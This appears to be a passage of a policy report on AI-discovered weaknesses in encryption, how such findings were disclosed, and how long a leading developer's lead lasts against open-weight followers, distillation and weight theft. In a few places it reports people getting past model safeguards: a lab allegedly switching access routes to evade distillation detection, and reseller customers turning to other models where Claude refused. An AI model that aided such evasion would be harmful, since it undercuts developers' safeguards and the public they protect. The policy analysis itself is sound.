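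Anthropic published cryptographic commitments for some of the findings it held back. Each commitment is a short code, or hash, that a standard formula computes from a document. Anyone with the document can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long document from its hash, and changing a single letter produces a different hash. When Anthropic publishes a report, readers can check it against the hash from April to confirm that the company had written it by then. Before publication, readers can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

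### The lattice papers

Anthropic also tested its models on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Most encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve the problems behind today's most common methods, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen "post-quantum" replacements that use different problems. Its two main standards use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

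Anthropic published its first results openly in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a method for signing documents digitally, and the other worked only on a cut-down version of a common cipher. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported that HAWK would need keys twice as long to remain as secure as before. NIST was still reviewing HAWK, which had not yet become a standard that people relied on. Neither attack affected any system in use, so defenders lost nothing by learning about them at the same time as everyone else.

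In November Anthropic had a more surprising result. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic on AI*, an employee posted a 283-page paper on the 15th in the online chat of about 20 leading cryptographers, who were to meet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the next day. The employee asked them to share it only with close collaborators. The cryptographers dropped their other work and spent the night analysing it.

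The paper described a way for a quantum computer to attack some of the lattice problems behind the two NIST standards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic explained that the method beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For keys of ordinary size, it is much slower.

A method can be faster in theory but slower in practice. Suppose that an old method takes 2^n steps to break a key of size n, and a new one takes n^20. For a key of size 100, the new method needs about 8 billion times as many steps as the old one, so a bank with keys of that size could ignore it. A mathematician would still call the new method a breakthrough because it is faster for large keys. For a key of size 200, the old method needs about 150 trillion times as many steps as the new one.

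Three independent researchers who had read the paper told NPR that the attack was completely impractical. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would require a quantum computer with many more atoms than the observable universe contains.

### A rumour about a different kind of encryption

The public heard about a breakthrough before it could read Anthropic's paper. On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a well-known quantum computing researcher, wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding cryptographic discoveries. The next day *Nature* ran a news story on the rumour that AI had broken internet encryption. By the weekend, people online were saying that a company had broken RSA-2048, a method that protects bank accounts and private messages, although Anthropic's paper had nothing to do with RSA. Elon Musk told his nearly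 240 million followers that he had heard the RSA claim from a few people.

Attempts to handle the news carefully made matters worse. The cryptographers had formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group and put up a website promising a statement to come. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to it without explanation. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), Mallory Knodel observes that people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe, when it showed that experts were coordinating as they should.

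A misused hash also gave away the paper's title. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that on 29 November Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Cardano, said he had been briefed on the paper and posted a hash of its title, which would let him prove later that he had known it. Somebody had recovered the title by the next morning. A hash hides a long report well, but a computer can test millions of guesses at a short title every second. Adding a long string of random characters to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

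Anthropic published four papers on the evening of 30 November, and the review group confirmed that they posed no short-term danger. By then, companies had spent a weekend preparing for a disaster. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain firm Mysten Labs, complained that people had lost two nights' sleep and wasted money on consultants. Elliot Glazer, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought a result this harmless had never needed secrecy.

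That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. The paper was so long and difficult that leading experts needed a night to judge how serious it was, and Anthropic also had to test whether anyone could extend the method to encryption in use. But these reasons better explain a delay of days than one of two weeks. CNN reports that the expected publication date kept moving, so the reviewers couldn't say anything because the news wasn't theirs to share.

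### Weaknesses in encryption already in use

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects secret government systems and breaks foreign codes, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agency named neither the companies nor the kind of encryption. A US official said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

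On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that they were the companies. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

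| | The lattice papers | The weaknesses reported to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| What they affect | Some post-quantum encryption, in theory | Some encryption now in use |
| Who heard first | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| What the public can read | Four papers with proofs | That weaknesses exist, and what to switch to |

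Outsiders can't check the second set of findings, but they have some reason to believe them. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays a Financial Times interview with Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. The companies also now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and they would be unlikely to rush such expensive work for publicity. A cryptographic commitment in the joint statement could have let readers verify later what each company had found by that date, but the statement doesn't include one.

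Press reports differ on how far the government went to limit further discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The Financial Times, as relayed by heise, reported that the agency wanted them to confine the work to small, defined teams that coordinated with it. The second request would contain the findings without ending the research. It would also give the NSA early knowledge of weaknesses it might want to use against foreign governments, so the agency has a stake in its own advice on what to keep secret.

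### A "significant threat" that isn't "immediate and widespread"

The NSA described the AI findings, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, it said in a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use.

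The two descriptions are compatible. The three agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so it could still have been serious but some years away, or urgent for a few systems. The audiences also differed, since the joint statement was for everyone and the NSA's advice was for operators of military and intelligence networks, whose secrets may have to be kept for decades.

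Long-lived secrets are at risk well before anyone can break the encryption protecting them. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. Suppose a ministry must keep a message secret for 15 years, and a foreign agency learns to break its encryption 8 years from now. If the agency recorded the message today, it could read it 7 years too early. Switching to new encryption next year would protect only later messages.

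So the advice to upgrade at once can be right even if nobody can break the encryption today. It is harder to tell how urgent the upgrade is for an ordinary company. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that the joint statement gave financial firms no timetable, technical requirements or details of the encryption affected. A bank with thousands of systems would like to know which to replace first, but the agencies couldn't say much about that without also telling attackers which systems to target.

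### What a warning gives away

A warning that leaves out every technical detail is still an idea hazard. Before December, a foreign laboratory using a model to look for weaknesses in common encryption could not know whether any existed. Now it knows that two companies found some, which justifies spending more time and computing power on the search. The companies also narrowed the search by stating that the weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in faulty software, and that they do not affect the post-quantum standards.

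Defenders needed the companies to say that the new standards were unaffected, because otherwise nobody would have known whether switching to them would help. Defenders also reveal information by acting on a warning. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from one widely used method. Anyone looking for the weakness could take this as a hint, though it may not have been a good one.

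The warning probably increased the danger less than the first atomic explosion did. Researchers had known since the 1990s that quantum computers would threaten these methods, and Anthropic had advertised its models' skill at cryptography in July. A capable rival was likely to try the same thing anyway, and the warning removes some of its doubt but doesn't explain how to do it.

Defenders, however, gained a lot, because the remedy already existed. Operators can replace old encryption with a post-quantum standard without knowing what is wrong with the old one. The NSA told them to upgrade hardware and software, and to isolate and monitor whatever they couldn't upgrade yet. Few findings suit a general warning without details as well as this one. The makers of DNA-screening software, for example, had no ready replacement, so they needed the dangerous data itself.

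Complete silence would have been worse for defenders and might not have lasted. The November rumour was wrong about Anthropic's paper, but Aaronson's guess that the companies held something serious was about right. James Lyne, who runs the security training firm SANS Institute, suspects that rumours about the two discoveries had merged. He told CNN that the companies should have denied sooner that encryption was dead.

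Anthropic could easily have said that its paper had nothing to do with RSA, but a broader denial would have been harder. The NSA had made its request about the research before the rumours began, so the company already knew of weaknesses in current encryption. Saying it had found nothing worrying would have misled people, and denying only the rumour about the paper might have led careful readers to ask what else it had found.

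### The arguments for openness and delay

Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try, since nothing else would make anyone trust cryptography more. The four lattice papers support his view, since one lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the type of lattice that the new standards use and the other three raised its confidence in a second type.

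Those results are useful to everyone who has to replace the old encryption, though they don't concern its weaknesses. After reading them, the review group advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and consider combining two methods so that an attacker has to break both. It also asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted their models and how much effort had gone into the attacks. Reports of failed attacks are valuable to defenders and carry much less risk than a successful method, though attackers can still use them to avoid wasting effort on the systems that resisted.

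Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, made a related argument that week. OpenAI and Anthropic paraphrase her as saying that slowing down legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a strong objection to an open-ended pause in research, especially since two companies had found weaknesses independently, but a weaker one to keeping a method secret for a while. The companies cited her in the same statement in which they declined to publish their own methods. If adversaries are likely to find the weaknesses anyway, the companies have more reason to warn defenders early.

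The argument for delaying publication is that replacing encryption takes time. CNN cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that about half of organisations have adopted more advanced encryption or plan to. Even the two companies that know what is wrong need until 2027 to finish replacing their own encryption. If they published the method now, anyone able to use it could attack systems before their owners had a chance to upgrade them. The number of people able to use it depends on how much computing power it needs, which neither company has disclosed.

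Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is good advice for unchecked results, but people will speculate in the meantime, as they did in November. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) proposes that independent reviewers issue short, dated updates on what they know, what must stay confidential and what anyone needs to do. The proposal is modelled on the updates about asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put the chance of an impact at 2.8%, then lowered it to 0.001% a week later after better observations.

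Astronomers had an easier task, because publishing the odds couldn't make the asteroid more dangerous. Even so, a two-line update in November could have said that reviewers were checking a theoretical result and that it didn't concern RSA. That would have given attackers nothing useful and might have spared many companies a weekend of worry.

Withholding a method also protects people only if its holders can keep it from being stolen. Newsbomb's *OpenAI και Anthropic εντόπισαν αδυναμίες στην κρυπτογράφηση του Διαδικτύου μέσω της ΑΙ* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about the third level of RAND's five-level security scale. At that level, they could withstand ordinary attacks but remained vulnerable to sophisticated spying by foreign states. The companies say they have since tightened security around their most capable models. Foreign intelligence services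 already store encrypted messages that they can't read, so they have more reason than anyone to steal the method. If one succeeded, it would know how to attack the old encryption while most of the cryptographers who might defend it were still unaware of the method.

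## How long containment lasts when other developers follow

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their methods of attacking encryption secret, but they couldn't stop another laboratory from finding the same weaknesses. Withholding a model has the same limitation. Opponents of withholding often argue that it achieves nothing, because someone else will soon release an equally capable model.

That argument works only if other developers will soon reach the same ability. They also have to reach it without help from the leading model's answers, since otherwise the leader could slow them down by withholding those answers. And their safeguards must be no better than the leader's, or the public would be safer if the others released first.

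Shevlane and Dafoe objected that every laboratory in a field can use the excuse that someone else will release the ability anyway. People who make this argument also tend to treat a likely release as a certain one. Suppose that five other developers could release the same ability within a year, and that each has a one in five chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 67%. That leaves about a one in three chance that none of them does, which the first developer gives up by releasing first.

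### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare the best open-weight models with the best hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index, and its page *Open-weight models* also gives a newer figure for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured both hacking and general ability in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

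| Measured by | What they compared with earlier hosted models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, many kinds of test | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

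The four-month average depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, took the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May and looked for the last date when no model was clearly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. They also note that companies sometimes hold back their best models, so the true gap is probably larger.

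AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated company networks. On the short tasks, it matched hosted models that were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because there were fewer networks than tasks.

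In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range, 4 to 8 months, based on outside data on general ability.

The time followers took to match earlier abilities is a poor guide to how long they will take to match a sudden advance. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best hosted models, with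 their safeguards off, averaged 20 of them.

Anthropic had hardly any lead over OpenAI, since both companies' models jumped in ability in the same month. A rival's hosted model may match an ability within weeks, but months pass before anyone can download a model that has it. There is therefore much better reason to expect another developer to match an ability soon than to expect one to publish the weights soon.

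None of these lags was measured in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's retrained, worst-case version of that open model roughly equalled o3 on biology tests less than four months after o3's release. But OpenAI made both models, so the comparison doesn't show how fast a rival could follow. Epoch AI has tested models on photographs of people's progress in assembling IKEA furniture, and open models were about seven months behind. That task is perhaps slightly closer than hacking to helping someone at a laboratory bench.

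### Whether followers need the leader's answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Dario Amodei argued in his July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones but can't let them catch up completely. If he is right, a company that sells access to its best model shortens its own lead.

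In the most prominent accusation, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, claimed in July 2026 that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that he cited information held by the US government. He said Moonshot had built an internal system that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

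There is some public evidence that K3 was distilled from Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but that text could have come from older Claude models or from conversations people had posted online.

In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of conducting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. These attributions come from a competitor and may be wrong. Even if they are right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved K3.

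*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the American claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The dates also limit what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and disabled it for everyone for part of that month, and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July.

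Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines an already trained model for particular tasks. Fable 5 could have helped with that stage, but it is very unlikely to have supplied K3's basic abilities. Moonshot may well have both used Claude's answers and designed a better architecture, but the specific claim about Fable 5 remains unproven.

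Chinese developers would probably follow without the outputs of American models, but more slowly. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a Reuters report in the Business Times that relies on unnamed sources. But Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month, which it built on a smaller existing model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation of the company's progress is that it is very good at its work, and notes that it released its first GLM model in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

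The published lags come from a period when followers could query most of the leading models. A model that nobody outside the company can use gives them nothing to distil, so its lead may last longer than four months, though nobody has measured how much longer. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that even harmless answers can pass on some dangerous ability, so safeguards on a hosted model help only partly. Safeguards may still have limited K3's hacking ability. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking, which would make sense if the model it learned from refused to demonstrate attacks.

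### Whether the followers' safeguards are worse

The pessimistic assumption about safeguards was mostly correct for the open-weight models of 2026. AISI reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and K3 helped with attacks without resistance. Developers that follow can also make an ability cheaper to use. One run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

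If a rival is about to publish a poorly protected model, the leading developer has a reason to give defenders early access to its own model, or even to offer the public a hosted version with safeguards. That reason doesn't extend to publishing the model's weights, because doing so would make an unprotected model available sooner.

Developers that follow can also delay or withhold their models' weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. DeepSeek now has a policy that allows it to withhold weights altogether.

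The Chinese government may decide for Chinese developers whether they can release a model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft export controls of 16 October would ban exports of 14 technologies and require licences for another 26. Companies had to start registering certain exports of all 40 immediately, although it isn't yet clear what counts as exporting an AI model. Whether someone else will release a similar model therefore depends partly on such decisions, which the first developer's example may influence.

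### When somebody steals the weights

Theft of a model's weights can end its developer's lead in a day. The thief gets all of the model's abilities, including those its safeguards keep from users, whereas distillation produces only an imperfect imitation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a thief can also study the weights to build a competing system.

Withholding a model prevents most distillation but doesn't protect its weights from theft. The risk of theft may even be greater for a withheld model, because its weights are worth more to a spy when no one can buy access. According to the Financial Times report cited earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic were still vulnerable to sophisticated spying by foreign states.

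An intelligence service that stole the weights would probably keep them secret. Few people could then misuse them, but defenders might not learn for months that their lead had ended. If a thief posted the weights online instead, anyone could use the model, but the loss would be obvious.

### What a four-month lead can repair

The value of a lead depends on how fast defenders can use it. If protection grows evenly from nothing to complete over the time a repair takes, the share of people protected when the lead ends is the length of the lead divided by the repair time, up to 100%.

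| Lead | Repair takes 2 months | Repair takes 12 months | Repair takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 months | 100% | 33% | 17% |
| 7 months | 100% | 58% | 29% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A four-month lead over other developers is long enough to finish a two-month repair, but it covers only about 17% of a two-year repair. Extending the lead to seven months raises that share to about 29% and makes no difference to the two-month repair.

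Software patches are the closest example of a quick repair, and Mozilla could use its head start with Mythos Preview immediately. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that after gaining access to the model, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

A patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it, and jyn, a blogger who urges the industry to hurry, calls installation the hard part. Browsers usually update themselves, but a hospital may be unable to interrupt the machines that run old software. Epoch AI and Anthropic have both found that models can now turn a published fix into a working attack, which puts anyone who hasn't yet updated in more danger. The 100% in the table is therefore too optimistic for people who update late.

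Replacing encryption takes longer, because an organisation has to find every system that uses the old method and change both ends of each connection. OpenAI and Anthropic, who know exactly what is wrong, expect to need until the first half of 2027. If a bank needed two years, a four-month lead would give it time to replace a sixth of its systems, but it could do better than the table suggests by replacing the most important ones first. No lead can protect messages that a foreign agency has already recorded.

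For vaccines, the assumption of even growth is wrong in the other direction. A vaccine one-sixth of the way through development protects nobody, so a four-month lead may produce no immunity. Amodei expects defence against an engineered virus to take years even in the best case. Defenders also need to know which virus to prepare for, and they can't learn that from a warning that a model is good at biology. They could use the time for measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiling masks or improving ventilation, though four months is short for those too.

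Delay has some value even if nobody repairs anything in the meantime, because people can't misuse a model they don't have. If a release carried a constant 3% chance of a catastrophe each year (an invented figure), delaying it by four months would avoid about one percentage point of risk. For biology, this may be most of the benefit of a short delay.

### What others can do after publication

Once the weights are public, the developer can do little, but others can still act. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) examine how choices by distributors and governments, as well as developers, could lead to a future attack.

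| Measure | Who must act | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on computing power | Governments, chip sellers, data centres | Weights already public; models trained on chips outside the controls |
| Limits at hosting sites | Sites that distribute models or run them for customers | Copies on private computers; sites that won't cooperate |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA makers, and governments that could require it | Hacking; chemical weapons; makers that don't screen |
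| Safety tests for all capable models | Governments, acting together | Weights already public; models trained in secret |

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The weights are a poor chokepoint. In January 2025 the US government introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the largest closed models. The requirement didn't apply to open models, as the law firm Perkins Coie noted at the time, and the Commerce Department rescinded the whole rule in November 2026.

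Restricting access to computing power is more promising, because a developer needs a lot of it to train the next model. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new American rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before providing advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Moonshot, which rents most of its training capacity, has been releasing a major model about every six months. The Business Times reports that the company expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

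If an open developer released a model every year instead of every six months, the average lag would grow by about three months, provided no other open developer filled the gap. The developer's newest model would be six months old on average, rather than three. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in determining whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

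Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model or its altered copies, which would deter people who look only at the first page of search results. Companies that run open models for customers can do more, because they can monitor requests, as Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. Neither can stop someone who already has the file and a suitable computer.

Screening DNA orders applies equally whether the customer got advice from a book, a hosted model or a stolen one. Reliable screening could make one step of the eight-step project fail nearly every time, which would keep the whole project unlikely to succeed however good the advice on the other seven. Screening works only if nearly every DNA maker takes part, since a customer needs just one that doesn't.

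Even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to the compulsory safety tests that Amodei proposed, but he thinks this may be possible because China doesn't want AI-made biological weapons either. The United States hasn't yet made such tests compulsory. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risks but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

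### Attackers who wait or go elsewhere

Critics argue that all these restrictions burden the wrong people. The law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts that Anthropic's worries about hacking are credible, but argues that limiting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced abilities. Professionals use open models to analyse sensitive data and to test the security of systems with the owner's permission. The firm wants rules based on a model's abilities and risks, and on enforceable controls, rather than on openness alone.

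The events of June 2026 support the complaint about legitimate users. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Khawam recounts that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that it is legally unsettled whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export.

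Restrictions on rival developers may also backfire. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that, besides the chip rules, the Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories it accuses of distillation. Critics cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* argue that cutting off chip sales mainly helps China's own chip industry grow, and that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. Kratsios himself distinguished secret, large-scale distillation from legal distillation, which developers use to make smaller and more efficient models.

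The critics are right that a well-funded group can wait. It can also use another company's model, as customers of the reselling platform did when Claude would have refused their questions. After four months, defenders will have fixed many of the software flaws the group hoped to use, but people will be about as vulnerable to a new virus as before. The critics' objection is therefore weakest for hacking and strongest for biology, where lasting obstacles such as DNA screening help more than a short delay.

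Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that early access helps defenders more than attackers, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, another expert quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Mozilla's record with Firefox supports Delangue's view for defenders who have skilled programmers and automatic updates. Hospitals lack both for much of their equipment, so they would need the delay most.
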